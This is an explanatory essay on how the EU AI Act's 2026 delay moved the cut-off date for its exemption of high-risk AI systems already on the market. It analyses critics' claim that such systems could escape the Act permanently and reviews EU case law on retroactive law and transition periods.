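# The EU AI Act's exemption for existing high-risk systems and the 2026 delay

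## What does the AI Act demand of high-risk systems, and what did the 2026 delay change?

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its parts start to apply on different dates. The heaviest duties concern "high-risk" systems, which the Act permits but regulates strictly because of their use (software that ranks job applicants, for example) or because of the product they belong to (such as the AI in a surgical robot). These duties were due to apply from August 2026. In July 2026, days before that deadline, the EU postponed them to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. The amending regulation, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, is also called the Digital Omnibus on AI.

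The 2026 delay postpones the Act's duties for high-risk systems and may also let more of them avoid those duties. The Act exempts most such systems that are already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly, so a later start gives more systems time to qualify.

### Which systems are high-risk?

The European Commission's overview page *AI Act* divides AI systems into four levels of risk. (The Commission is the EU's executive and drafts its laws, which the Parliament and the Council, made up of national governments, then pass.) The highest level consists of nine practices that the Act bans, including social scoring and the untargeted scraping of faces from the internet or CCTV to build recognition databases. Eight bans took effect in February 2025. The amending regulation added the ninth, which has applied since 2 December 2026 and covers AI that generates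 child sexual abuse material or intimate images of real people without their consent. High-risk systems are the second level. The third is systems with only transparency duties, such as chatbots, which must make clear that they are machines. The fourth is everything else, such as spam filters, on which the Act imposes almost no requirements.

There are two routes to high-risk status, and they have different starting dates, so the difference matters for the rest of the story.

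A system can be high-risk because of its use. Annex III to the Act lists the sensitive uses, which include hiring, education, credit scoring, critical infrastructure, policing and border control. A program that sorts CVs for a recruiter is an Annex III system. The classification depends on the purpose the developer intends, so the same sorting technique, sold to rank wine reviews, would carry none of these duties. Under Article 6(3), a developer can treat a system with a listed use as not high-risk if it concludes that the system poses no significant risk, for example because it only does a narrow preparatory task. The developer must then put that assessment in writing before the system goes on sale, and register the system.

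A system can also be high-risk because it is, or is part of, a regulated product. Annex I lists the relevant EU product laws, including those on medical devices, toys and lifts. A system falls under Annex I if it is a product covered by one of those laws, or a safety component of such a product, and if the product must be checked by an outside body. The Commission gives the example of AI in robot-assisted surgery. Lawmakers narrowed this route slightly in 2026. AI that serves only convenience, efficiency or performance no longer counts as a safety component unless its failure would endanger someone's health or safety (full text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Lawmakers also removed machinery from the Act's direct scope, and the Commission must instead add matching requirements to the EU's machinery regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028.

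### What must providers and deployers do?

The Act divides duties between the provider and the deployer. The provider develops a system, or has someone develop it, and supplies it under its own name. The deployer uses the system in its work. If a software firm sells a CV-sorting tool to a supermarket chain, the firm is the provider and the supermarket is the deployer. A bank that builds a credit-scoring model for its own loan desk is both.

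Most of the duties fall on the provider. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows the whole Act with the 2026 changes marked. Articles 9 to 15 contain the requirements for the system itself, which for the CV-sorting tool are roughly as follows.

Throughout the tool's life, the software firm must work out how the tool could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights (by marking down women, for example), reduce those risks, and test whether the fixes work. The training and test data must be relevant and representative enough for the job, and the firm must check them for bias. It must also write technical documentation that lets an authority judge whether the tool complies. The tool must log events automatically so that someone can later trace what went wrong, and the firm must give the supermarket instructions that cover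 how accurate the tool is and where it tends to fail. A human must be able to oversee the tool, which includes understanding its limits, overruling its ranking and stopping it. The tool must also be accurate, robust and secure against attack to a degree that suits its purpose.

The firm must then show that it has done all this. The JRC, the Commission's in-house research service, describes two ways to do so. One is a quality management system, which is the firm's written procedures for design, testing, data and record-keeping. The other is a conformity assessment, a check before sale that the system meets the requirements. Providers of most Annex III systems do this check themselves. Some biometric systems, such as remote face recognition, may need an outside body to do it, and Annex I systems go through the procedure their own product law already prescribes.

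Before sale, the provider must also register most Annex III systems in an EU database. After sale, the provider must keep collecting evidence on how the system performs in use and report serious incidents to the authorities.

The supermarket has fewer duties. It must follow the instructions, put competent people in charge of oversight, and make sure any input data it controls are suitable. It must also monitor the tool, warn the provider if something looks dangerous, and keep the logs for at least six months. An employer must tell its workers before it uses a high-risk system on them, and a deployer must tell people when an Annex III system makes or helps make decisions about them. Public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and banks and insurers that score credit or price life and health insurance must also assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before they first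 use it. Public authorities must register their use as well.

Several of these duties, especially those on data, logging and human control, concern how a system is built, so they are much easier to meet during development than after the system has been running for years.

### How did the dates move?

The 2024 Act gave systems on the Annex I route a year longer to comply than those on the Annex III route. The amending regulation shortens this gap because it delays the rules for Annex III systems by more time.

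| Route | Example | Original start | Start now | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annex III (use) | CV-sorting software | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| Annex I (product) | AI in a surgical robot | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

On 19 November 2025, the Commission proposed a more flexible start date as part of a package to simplify EU digital law, described in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*. The rules would have applied to Annex III systems six months after the Commission decided that technical standards and other help for companies were ready, and to Annex I systems twelve months after that decision. If the decision came late or never came, the rules would have started anyway on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems.

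The Parliament and the Council both settled their positions in March 2026, the Parliament on the 26th. In the deal they reached on 7 May, they dropped the conditional start and made the Commission's latest possible dates the only dates. The Council's announcement, carried by the EU's diplomatic service in *Artificial Intelligence* (EEAS, 2026), calls this a "fixed timeline". The change gives companies certainty, but it also means the rules will start on those dates whether the standards arrive early or late.

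The negotiators were in a hurry because the old date would have stood without a new law. The Parliament approved the text at first reading on 16 June (European Parliament, 2026), and the Council followed on 29 June. The law is dated 8 July and was published on 24 July as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026). It entered into force on 27 July, six days before the original start date for Annex III systems.

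The delay covers Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, which set out how systems are classified as high-risk, the requirements for those systems, and the duties of providers and deployers. Other parts of the Act followed their own timetables. The early bans and the rules for general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, were already in effect. Most of the remaining rules, including those on registration and on monitoring after sale, began to apply on 2 August 2026, but they have little effect on high-risk systems until the classification rules apply.

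### Why did the EU delay, and is the problem solved?

The lawmakers gave their reasons for postponing the rules in the recitals, the non-binding numbered paragraphs that come before an EU law's articles and explain it. In recital 2 they blame delays in the technical standards and in the national arrangements for supervising AI and assessing conformity. They write that these delays together had made the burden of compliance "heavier than expected". In recital 40 they add that keeping the August 2026 date would have risked a significant rise in costs and jeopardized the effective start of the rules.

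Missing standards were a reason to delay the Act because its requirements are broad. A provider has to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, for example, but the Act doesn't specify what that is for a CV-sorting tool. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that harmonised standards translate such legal requirements into technical specifications. European standards bodies write them at the Commission's request. Once the Official Journal has listed a standard, authorities must presume that a system that follows it meets the requirements the standard covers. Using standards is voluntary, so the Act could have started without them. Compliance would still have been possible, but probably with higher costs and more confusion, because each provider would have had to work out for itself what the requirements meant without knowing whether the authorities would agree.

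The Commission asked two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for the standards in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note last updated in October 2026. The bodies missed that deadline and an extended one in August 2025. That October, they decided that if a draft did well in its public consultation, they would skip the final formal vote and leave any comments for the next version. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls the step "exceptional and temporary".

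The standardisation process has so far produced one standard with legal effect, EN 18286 on quality management. It was published in July 2026, and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents it as the first standard in support of the Act. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* records that it gained legal effect on 14 October 2026, when a Commission decision listing it took effect. According to the Parliament, the other standards that the Commission asked for were still in development that month. Luxembourg's public portal for standards, Portail Qualité, lists drafts on risk management, logging, transparency, human oversight and cybersecurity. The missing standards cover the requirements for the system itself, which providers were already finding hard to interpret, whereas EN 18286 deals mainly with how a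 provider organises its work. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that in late November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the process more open.

Progress among the authorities is harder to gauge. The Act's chapter on governance has applied since August 2025, yet in July 2026 lawmakers still cited the lateness of national authorities as a reason for delay. They also gave each country until August 2027 to open a regulatory sandbox, a supervised setting in which companies can try out new AI. Outside bodies that already check products such as medical devices have until 28 January 2028 to apply for designation under the Act. Progress is more visible at EU level. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Act's Advisory Forum, which brings together companies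 and civil society, held its second meeting on 16 November 2026. The Forum elected its chairs and adopted its rules of procedure at that meeting, which suggests it is still setting itself up.

With a year left before the rules apply to Annex III systems, both official reasons for the delay are still partly true. Postponing the rules again would require another law.

The start dates also determine which systems are exempt. Article 111(2), which lawmakers reworded but kept when they moved the dates, covers older high-risk systems. A system counts as older if its provider placed it on the market, or put it into service, before the start date. "Placing on the market" means first supplying a system in the EU for distribution or use in business, and "putting into service" means supplying it for first use or starting to use one's own. Apart from the bans and a separate deadline for systems meant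 for public authorities, the Act applies to the providers and deployers of these older systems only if, from the start date on, "those systems are subject to significant changes in their designs", in the wording that the Future of Life Institute reproduces.

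## What is the argument that systems could escape the Act for good?

Outside the public sector, the exemption has no end date. A hiring tool that qualifies could stay outside the Act for as long as anyone uses it, unless its design changes significantly. Joana Soares, a freelance journalist in Brussels, argued in *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (the online magazine Tech Policy Press, 2 April 2026) that the delay could therefore leave some of the most sensitive uses of AI "permanently outside its oversight".

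### What did the article report?

At that point the delay was likely but not yet law. The Parliament and the Council had settled their positions, and their negotiators had first met with the Commission on 26 March. Both institutions wanted the start dates that later became law. The Parliament had voted for fixed dates, which SCL's *European Parliament agrees position on AI Act changes* (2026) attributes to a wish for predictability.

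Neither the European Parliament nor the Council of the European Union was trying to narrow the exemption that the people Soares interviewed had criticised. The amendments in Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) change a neighbouring paragraph of Article 111, on marking AI-generated content, but leave the paragraph on high-risk systems alone. Two weeks after Soares's article, the Council's *Revised mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026) listed five political questions for the next round of talks: the new bans, the treatment of products such as toys and medical devices, the powers of the Commission's AI Office, the deadline for marking AI-generated content, and the deadline for national sandboxes.

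One of them was Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of the Parliament, who called the clause "a loophole" and "a weak spot". He told Soares that the timeline encourages companies to start selling their systems "before the Act enters into force". He presumably meant before the high-risk rules start to apply, since the Act entered into force in 2024. He thought the incentive would be strongest for the riskiest systems, because those have the most obligations to avoid.

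For example, Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the original Act, said that hiring software placed on the market before 2 December 2027 "may remain outside the AI Act indefinitely" unless someone substantially alters it after that date.

Suppose two firms develop nearly identical CV-sorting tools. One makes its first sale in November 2027 and the other in January 2028. The second firm must check its data for bias, build in logging and human oversight, and document this work before it can sell the tool. The first firm never has to do this under the Act, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. The exemption covers deployers too, so a supermarket that uses the older tool has no duty under the Act to tell applicants that software helped reject them.

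The third critic, Bram Vranken, a researcher and campaigner at Corporate Europe Observatory, which tracks business lobbying in Brussels, went further than Caroli. He thought "a large part" of the high-risk systems that reach the market before December 2027 "will never have to comply with the rules", and that some companies might rush risky systems to market to avoid compliance costs. His organisation blames lobbying for the whole simplification drive. It and another group, LobbyControl, found that 69% of Commission meetings in 2025 were with business groups and 16% with NGOs. Those figures may help explain why the EU reopened the Act, but they don't indicate how many systems the exemption will cover.

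### What are the steps of the argument?

Neither Soares nor the people she quotes set out the whole argument in order. Put together, it runs like this:

1. High-risk systems that are on the market before the cut-off date are exempt.
2. The delay moves the cut-off date later.
3. Many sensitive systems will be on the market by then, including some that firms rushed out for that purpose.
4. Few of these systems will change enough afterwards to lose the exemption.
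5. No other law supervises them adequately.

Therefore, a significant part of the market for high-risk AI will stay permanently outside oversight.

Premise 1 closely follows Article 111(2). As Soares mentions, though, the article makes an exception for systems intended for public authorities, which must comply by 2030 whether or not they change. This exception covers many of the most sensitive uses on the Act's list, such as policing and border control, so the worry about permanent exemption mainly concerns products and private uses like hiring and credit scoring.

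Premise 2 is true only because lawmakers changed two articles instead of one. Article 113 sets the start dates for the high-risk rules, and Article 111 contains the exemption. The 2024 version of Article 111, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 111* prints alongside the new one, exempted systems that were on the market before 2 August 2026. The amending regulation replaced that date with "the date of application of Chapter III", so the cut-off now moves with the rules' start date. If lawmakers had postponed only the rules, a hiring tool first sold in early 2027 would have had to comply from December 2027, but under the new wording it is exempt.

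The delay causes only part of the problem. Under the old wording, a hiring tool that went on sale in 2023 would have been exempt anyway. For Annex III systems, the delay extends the exemption only to those that first reach the market between 2 August 2026 and 1 December 2027, a window of sixteen months. For Annex I systems, the window is probably two years. The old cut-off of August 2026 applied to them too, even though their rules were due to start a year later. If each group now has its own cut-off, which is the natural reading, theirs has moved to August 2028.

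Premise 3 contains two predictions. The first is that firms will go on selling high-risk systems in the meantime, as they already do. EDRi's *AI Omnibus deal* (2026), a statement by a network of European digital-rights groups, points out that AI is already in use in workplaces, health, education, policing and the justice system. The second, more speculative prediction is that firms will bring launches forward to beat the deadline. Lagodinsky and Vranken both describe a motive for this, but neither names a firm that is doing it. The argument can hold even if the second prediction is wrong, provided that enough systems reach the market in the normal course of business.

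The word "permanently" depends most on premise 4, which nobody in the article argues for. It appears only as a condition, in the "unless" of Caroli's example. Providers update software all the time. If retraining a CV-sorting model on new data often counts as a significant change, most exempt tools could lose their exemption within a few years, but if it rarely does, a provider could keep improving an exempt tool for a decade without losing the exemption.

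The article has little on premise 5 either. Lagodinsky and Caroli were objecting to a different plan, the Parliament's proposal to take toys, medical devices and other products out of the Act's direct rules and leave them to their own product laws. Lagodinsky told Soares that existing product laws lack safeguards specific to AI. Caroli said that a chatbot in a doll could tell a child to do something harmful and that nobody would be able to hold the manufacturer accountable. In the end, only machinery moved out of the Act's direct rules. Their objection applies to exempt products to some extent, since an exempt doll would also depend on toy-safety law where the Act would otherwise have applied. It has little bearing on hiring or credit scoring, which aren't products of that kind.

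### How strong a claim do the premises support?

Caroli made the weak claim that some high-risk systems may stay exempt indefinitely. This relies almost entirely on premise 1. It requires only that a few private systems be on the market before the cut-off and not change significantly afterwards, which is very likely. The claim was already true of the 2024 Act, before anyone proposed a delay.

The strong claim is that a large part of the market will stay exempt. It requires premises 3 and 4 in full, along with real figures for how many systems reach the market before the cut-off and how many of those avoid significant change. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 high-risk systems are in private use in 2032 and that 400 of them were on the market before the cut-off. If three-quarters of the 400 have changed significantly by then, 100 systems are still exempt, or a tenth of the total.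 If only a quarter have changed, 300 are still exempt. The legal text doesn't settle which is closer to the truth. Blaming the delay for the result also requires premise 2, and the count should then include only the systems that the later cut-off added.

Vranken and Soares also measure the exempt share against different totals. Vranken spoke of a large part of the systems launched before December 2027. He could be right even if those systems become a small share of the market as firms launch new ones. Soares ends with the possibility that "a significant part of the market" will be beyond the Act's reach by the time its strictest rules apply. That is quite plausible for December 2027, when nearly everything on sale will be older than the rules, but much less obvious for 2035. The exempt share should fall as firms replace old products, though perhaps slowly. According to recital 39 of the amending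 regulation, in the Official Journal of the European Union, a provider can keep selling new units of an exempt model as long as the design stays the same.

A system exempt from the Act's high-risk duties is still subject to some oversight. The Act's own bans apply to it, and so do other laws, such as those on data protection and discrimination. Near the start of her article, Soares warns that sensitive systems could escape the EU's oversight, but at the end she writes of the reach of the AI Act. Premises 1 to 4 can support only the claim about the Act. The broader claim about oversight also needs premise 5, which someone could reject while accepting the first four. For example, they might agree that an old hiring tool will never have to meet the Act's logging requirement but still think that discrimination law gives rejected applicants enough protection.

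### Which 2030 deadline applies to public authorities?

The article gives one wrong date, 31 December 2030, as the deadline for systems intended for public authorities. Both the adopted text and the 2024 Act set that deadline at 2 August 2030.

The later date is in Article 111(1). AI that forms part of certain large EU databases, such as those for visas and border checks, has until 31 December 2030 to comply if it was on the market or in service before 2 August 2027, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu.

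No proposal under discussion in April 2026 seems to explain the discrepancy. The negotiators' comparison table of 8 May, which the Bavarian business association vbw has put online, shows the Commission's proposal, the positions of the Parliament and the Council, and the draft agreement, and the date is 2 August 2030 in all four. The most likely explanation is that the article mixed up two neighbouring paragraphs. The five-month difference doesn't affect the argument, but it would matter to a public body planning its compliance work.

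### Did others take up the argument?

The closest match came the same month from BEUC, which represents consumer organisations across Europe. Its recommendations for the negotiations, *AI Omnibus* (2026), opposed both the delay and "the proposed extension of the grace period" for high-risk systems already on the market. By listing the two separately, BEUC identified the change that makes premise 2 true, but it did not say that systems would escape for good. It also asked lawmakers to make any delay unconditional and non-renewable, and they did at least drop the conditions.

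Critics of the deal negotiators reached in May mostly objected to the delay. EDRi urged the Parliament to reject it because harmful systems could be sold or used "for longer" without the full safeguards. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus* has the same passage word for word, so the two are better counted as one statement. In June, EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) again described the delay as a longer wait before important safeguards apply. When the Council adopted the law on 29 June, BEUC's *EU adopts the AI Omnibus* (2026) warned that consumers might use high-risk systems for "several more years" without the expected protections.

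These statements understate the problem if Soares and her sources are right. BEUC wrote that companies using AI in hiring, credit scoring or insurance won't have to prove that their systems are safe until December 2027. This is correct for new systems launched after that date, but the date doesn't apply to exempt systems, so the companies using them may never have to prove that they are safe.

Other critics were more concerned with how the EU makes its AI rules or what the rules contain. On 21 May, Euronews (2026) quoted Lagodinsky's complaint that "we cannot constantly reopen the legislative process". He wanted the Commission and the AI Office to fill gaps faster through guidance and enforcement. In September, the legal blog Verfassungsblog (2026) published a critique whose author thought most of the Act's problems concerned content, not timing.

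ECNL's *AI Omnibus*, by a European group that works on civil-society law, calls a different clause "possibly the biggest loophole in the AI Act". That clause lets providers decide for themselves that a system with a listed use is not high-risk. The Commission wanted to remove the duty to register such decisions, but lawmakers kept it. A provider that can justify such a decision does not need to rush its product out before December 2027, because this exemption from the high-risk duties has no cut-off date.

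## Does the rule against retroactive law require the exemption?

Soares attributes the gap to a general legal principle, writing that older systems escape the Act because "the rules are not retroactive". If that were the full explanation, the exemption would hardly be a loophole, because lawmakers would have had no choice about it and critics would really be objecting to a basic principle of law.

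The high-risk rules wouldn't be retroactive even if they covered every old hiring tool from December 2027 onwards. EU law treats penalising people for what they did before a rule existed very differently from regulating what they do afterwards with something they already had.

### What makes a law retroactive?

A law is retroactive when it changes the legal effect of something people finished doing before it applied. If it governs only the future effects of a situation that began earlier, lawyers call this immediate application.

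Suppose a software firm sells a supermarket a CV-sorting tool in October 2026, and staff have no way to overrule the tool's ranking. A law that applied from 2028 would be retroactive if it fined the firm for that sale, because the firm completed the sale when it was legal and can't undo it.

If the law instead required human oversight of every such tool from 2028, the 2026 sale would stay legal, and nobody would owe anything for the applicants the tool turned down in 2027. The firm and the supermarket would only have to change how the tool handles later applicants, or stop using it. This is immediate application. It might cost the firm more than the fine would have, which may be why people often call such laws retroactive, but the courts apply different tests to immediate application and retroactivity.

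### What has the Court of Justice allowed?

The leading case on retroactivity is *Racke v Hauptzollamt Mainz* (1979), decided by the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court. During the currency crisis of 1973, a German firm took Yugoslavian wine out of its customs warehouse, and the customs office charged the firm a levy meant to offset exchange-rate swings. The regulation that first extended the levy to this wine came out on 12 March but applied from 26 February.

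The Court held that legal certainty, the principle that people must be able to know what the law requires, generally stops an EU measure from taking effect before its publication. It allowed exceptions "where the purpose to be achieved so demands" and where the measure respects legitimate expectations, meaning what the people affected could reasonably count on. The wine levy met both conditions. It could work properly only if it followed currency movements closely, traders had to expect that such movements might extend such levies to new goods, and the Commission had taken steps to alert the industries concerned. The backdating also covered only two weeks.

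Even retroactive law is sometimes valid, but the conditions are strict. EU institutions must also give specific reasons for backdating a measure. In *Diversinte SA and Iberlacta SA v Administración Principal de Aduanas* (1993), the Court of Justice held that backdating a charge on milk powder from Spain was unlawful because the Commission had given no such reasons. A fine for a sale that was legal at the time would face a further obstacle, since the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights forbids retroactive criminal penalties.

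Immediate application, by contrast, is presumed. The classic case is *Brock* (case 68/69), about a German miner's pension. The miner had also paid into the Dutch miners' scheme for 75 months between 1927 and 1933, and he wanted those contributions to help him qualify for a higher German pension. An EU regulation made them count from 1 January 1964, but his pension dated from the 1950s. The insurer argued that the regulation couldn't apply to a pension that had already fallen due.

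Roemer (1970), the advocate general who advised the Court before it ruled, disagreed in *Opinion of Mr advocate-general Roemer*. He relied on an earlier judgment, *Singer*, in which the Court had said that new rules "determine in the present legal consequences of actions in the past" unless lawmakers expressly provide otherwise. On his reading, the insurer owed nothing extra for the years before 1964 but had to recalculate the pension from then on. The Court agreed. It repeated the general rule in *Licata* (case 270/84), a 1986 dispute between an official and the EU's Economic and Social Committee. Under that rule, a new law applies to the future effects of situations that arose under the old one, unless the new law provides otherwise.

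The Court has applied the same principle to people who stood to lose from a new rule. This matters because new rules for existing AI systems would mostly impose costs, whereas *Brock* concerned a pension increase. *Land Nordrhein-Westfalen v Pokrzeptowicz-Meyer* (2002) concerned a Polish language assistant at a German university who had signed a fixed-term contract before an agreement between the EU and Poland banned discrimination in working conditions. The Court held that the ban applied to the rest of her contract, even though her employer had agreed the terms under the old rules.

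The closest parallel to a software firm's position is the Court of Justice's *Butterfly Music v Cemed* (1999), in which a company had invested in a lawful product and then lost the right to go on selling it. Butterfly wanted to copy and sell old recordings that had entered the public domain, but a directive then lengthened the term of protection and revived the rights in them. Italian law gave companies in Butterfly's position only a limited period to sell the copies they had already made. The Court accepted this, holding that legitimate expectations don't generally prevent new rules from governing the future consequences of old situations.

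Lawmakers can also decide how a new rule applies to existing situations. In *Commission v Moravia Gas Storage* (2015), the Court said that a new rule doesn't apply to situations that have become definitive under the old law but "does apply to their future effects", unless it comes with special provisions on timing. Article 111(2) of the AI Act is such a provision, and it replaces the ordinary rule with a more generous one for existing systems.

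The boundary can be hard to find. The *Moravia* dispute began when Czech authorities let a gas company keep rivals out of 90% of a new storage site for 15 years. The EU replaced its gas directive while the Commission was reviewing that decision. The Commission applied the new directive at once, but the EU's lower court said it should have kept to the old one (Kokott, 2014, *European Commission v Moravia Gas Storage a.s*). The Court of Justice sided with the Commission. In *Pokrzeptowicz-Meyer*, the Court had said that courts should read substantive rules as covering situations that arose before the rules took effect only where this clearly follows from their wording, purpose or structure. Lawmakers who want a new law to cover existing products should therefore say so explicitly.

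### What must lawmakers give the owners of existing products?

Lawmakers mainly have to give existing businesses time to adjust to a new law. *Berlington* (2015) concerned Hungary's abrupt ban on slot machines outside casinos, which forced arcades with valid licences to switch off their machines in October 2012. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Hungarian legislation which prohibits the operation of slot machines outside casinos* (2015), a press release on the judgment, states that a legislature that revokes a licence to carry on a business must provide either reasonable compensation or a transitional period long enough for the holder to adapt. The Court did not give the arcades a right to keep the old law. A business can't count on the law never changing, but it can challenge how a change is introduced.

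The same idea applies to deadlines. In a VAT case summarized by the legal database Lexploria, a country had shortened the time limit for reclaiming wrongly collected tax, including for existing claims. The Court accepted that a country may do this if the new limit is reasonable and people get an adequate period to file claims under the old one.

No formula determines how long a transition AI needs, but the AI Act's timetable compares well with these cases. Counting from the Act's entry into force, providers of Annex III systems will have had three years and four months to prepare, and those of Annex I systems four years. A firm that launches a hiring tool in 2027 can read the requirements before it starts writing code. It can fairly complain that most of the technical standards are still missing. That complaint would justify a longer transition, but it would be much weaker once the standards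 were published.

Courts also tend to leave such judgments to lawmakers. In *Racke*, the Court of Justice said that EU institutions have wide discretion in assessing complex economic situations. It would intervene only for a manifest error, a misuse of power or a clear breach of the limits of that discretion. A challenge to a two- or three-year transition for existing AI systems would therefore probably fail.

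The exemption complicates the question because it now creates expectations of its own. A firm that sells a tool in 2027 can point to a published law that exempts the tool. If the EU later added an end date, the firm would have a better case for a generous transition than if Article 111(2) had never existed. It still couldn't insist on keeping the exemption forever, on the *Berlington* reasoning.

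### How have other EU laws treated what already existed?

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, made no general exception for existing activity. It entered into force in May 2016 and applied from 25 May 2018. Under recital 171, companies had to bring existing processing into line within those two years. A shop that had built a customer database in 2010, for example, had to make it comply by May 2018. It could keep relying on its customers' old consent only if it had obtained that consent in a way that met the GDPR's conditions. Otherwise it had to ask again, find another legal basis or stop using the data.

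The Medical Devices Regulation of 2017 is a closer comparison than the GDPR, because much of the AI Act regulates products when they are sold, while the GDPR regulates ongoing processing. Manufacturers may keep selling many devices certified under the old rules, but only until fixed dates. A 2023 amendment set these at 31 December 2027 for most of the riskiest devices, including many implants, and 31 December 2028 for the lower-risk classes. The design and purpose must not change significantly, and the manufacturer had to apply for certification under the new rules by May 2024. The new regulation's rules on monitoring devices after sale and reporting incidents have covered these older devices since 2021.

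This model is more lenient than it may look. The end dates stop new sales, so a hospital can keep using a scanner it bought earlier. Lawmakers have also postponed the dates because too few certification bodies were ready, a problem the AI Act shares. The older devices had at least passed a check under the previous device laws, whereas an old hiring tool may never have had a check designed for AI.

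The Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 law on the security of connected products and software, has an exemption much like Article 111(2). Products placed on the market before 11 December 2027 have to meet its requirements only if someone substantially modifies them after that date. But the law makes an exception for reporting. From 11 September 2026, manufacturers must report security flaws that attackers are exploiting, and severe security incidents, for older products too. A manufacturer can do this whatever the product's age, because it only has to report what it learns now. The AI Act has a comparable duty to report serious incidents, but Article 111(2) makes no such exception for private systems.

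In a copyright case described in Wolters Kluwer's *A Bittersweet Symphony for the Belgian National Orchestra*, the Belgian government argued that a 2019 directive couldn't affect a decree on musicians' rights that predated the directive's deadline by a few days. The Court of Justice rejected this argument. The directive covers all works still protected on 7 June 2021, including older music, but doesn't affect contracts concluded or rights acquired before then.

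These laws all apply to some existing products or activities, and none of them is invalid for that reason. The AI Act also applies to some existing systems, such as those meant for public authorities, which have until 2030 to comply.

### What if a provider can no longer comply?

The best argument for the exemption is that some of the Act's duties concern work that a provider finished years ago. Article 10 covers how providers collect, label and clean their training data. The technical documentation must describe where the data came from, how the provider selected them and why it made its main design choices, and it must include dated and signed test reports.

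The firm behind the 2026 CV tool might struggle to do this in 2028. The engineer who chose the training data may have left without keeping notes. The firm may have deleted the CVs it used for training, perhaps because the GDPR requires companies to delete personal data they no longer need. If the tool is built on another company's language model, the firm may never have known what data that model was trained on. If nobody ran a required test, the firm has no test report to sign.

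Formally, a duty to hold these documents in 2028 is still immediate application, since the duty would apply only from 2028 onwards. But if the firm can't comply because of what it did or didn't write down in 2025, then in practice the law penalises it for its past conduct. A court might well find that disproportionate, especially if the firm could comply only by withdrawing a tool that worked well.

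The conformity assessment is meant to take place before the sale, so a tool sold in 2026 can no longer be assessed at the intended time. EU product laws usually require a product to meet the rules in force when its manufacturer placed it on the market, and Article 111(2) follows that pattern.

This is a serious objection to applying the whole Act to old systems immediately, but it doesn't justify exempting them from everything. A provider that has lost its training data can still test the tool, for instance by submitting pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's name or sex and comparing the rankings. It can also write down what it knows and state which records are missing. Lawmakers could accept such evidence for older systems, or waive the documents that a provider can no longer produce. If the gaps were too serious, the provider could retrain the model on data it can document, though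 for a small firm that might cost almost as much as building a new product.

Data protection authorities faced a milder version of this problem under the GDPR, which requires companies to assess high-risk processing before they begin it. In guidelines from 2017, the authorities asked companies to assess existing processing only where the risks had changed. They relaxed the duty that was hardest to meet after the fact, but the rest of the GDPR still applied.

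Many of the AI Act's duties don't depend on old records. The supermarket can tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system, and it can assign competent staff to check the rankings. The software firm can register the tool and report serious incidents. Automatic logging and an override button are harder to add because someone may have to rebuild part of the software, but the firm can add them without knowing how it picked its training data in 2025.

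### How much of the exemption was a choice?

Lawmakers had to leave past sales alone and give companies reasonable time to adapt. They probably also had to allow for records that no longer exist. A transition period with lighter documentation rules for old systems would have met all three requirements.

EU lawmakers' explanations fit this reading. In recital 177 of the 2024 Act, they cited legal certainty, time to adapt and the wish to avoid disrupting the market as reasons for the exemption. In recital 39 of the amending regulation, they mention "sufficient time" for providers and the need for clearer rules. Neither recital mentions retroactivity. Of the reasons given, legal certainty is the closest to it, but a fixed end date that companies know years in advance is at least as certain as an exemption that depends on what counts as a significant change. Companies need time to adapt only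 if they will eventually have to comply, and the provider of a private system that never changes significantly won't have to.

The lack of an end date was therefore a policy choice, and so was the decision to exempt deployers along with providers. If a supermarket ranks applicants in 2029, applying the rules to that use would not be retroactive, however old the software is. The rule against retroactive law gives even less reason to exempt the new copies that recital 39 allows. If the supermarket first buys the tool in 2029, the sale and every use take place after the rules have started, yet both are exempt because the provider sold the same model to someone else in 2026.

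## When does a system count as already on the market?

Of the two nearly identical CV-ranking tools described earlier, the one first sold in November 2027 is exempt and the rival's, first sold in January 2028, isn't. If more employers buy the November tool in 2029, their copies are exempt too under recital 39 of the amending regulation, even though the rules will have applied for more than a year by then.

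That outcome depends on definitions taken from product law and on a non-binding recital. The cut-off is also less clear than it looks because lawmakers replaced a specific date with a cross-reference.

### What counts as a first sale?

Article 111(2) covers systems placed on the market or put into service before the cut-off. Article 3 of the Act, in Osborne Clarke's marked-up version, defines "making available on the market" as any commercial supply of a system for distribution or use in the EU, whether or not anyone pays. "Placing on the market" is the first such supply. "Putting into service" covers both supply directly to a deployer for first use and the provider's own use.

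If the firm supplies its CV tool to a reseller in November 2027, it has placed the tool on the market, even if no employer uses it until February 2028. When the reseller passes it on to a supermarket, the reseller makes it available but doesn't place it on the market again. A free licence counts as much as a paid one if it is part of the firm's business. Sales outside the EU don't count, so a tool that American employers have used since 2020 is new for this purpose if it gets its first EU customer in January 2028.

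Most hiring software now runs on the provider's servers, and employers log in to use it. Giving an employer access is a way of supplying the tool for use, and the definitions don't require a disc or a download. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on the Act's bans treat cloud access as a form of supply. Recital 97 of the 2024 Act similarly includes online interfaces among the ways to place general-purpose models on the market.

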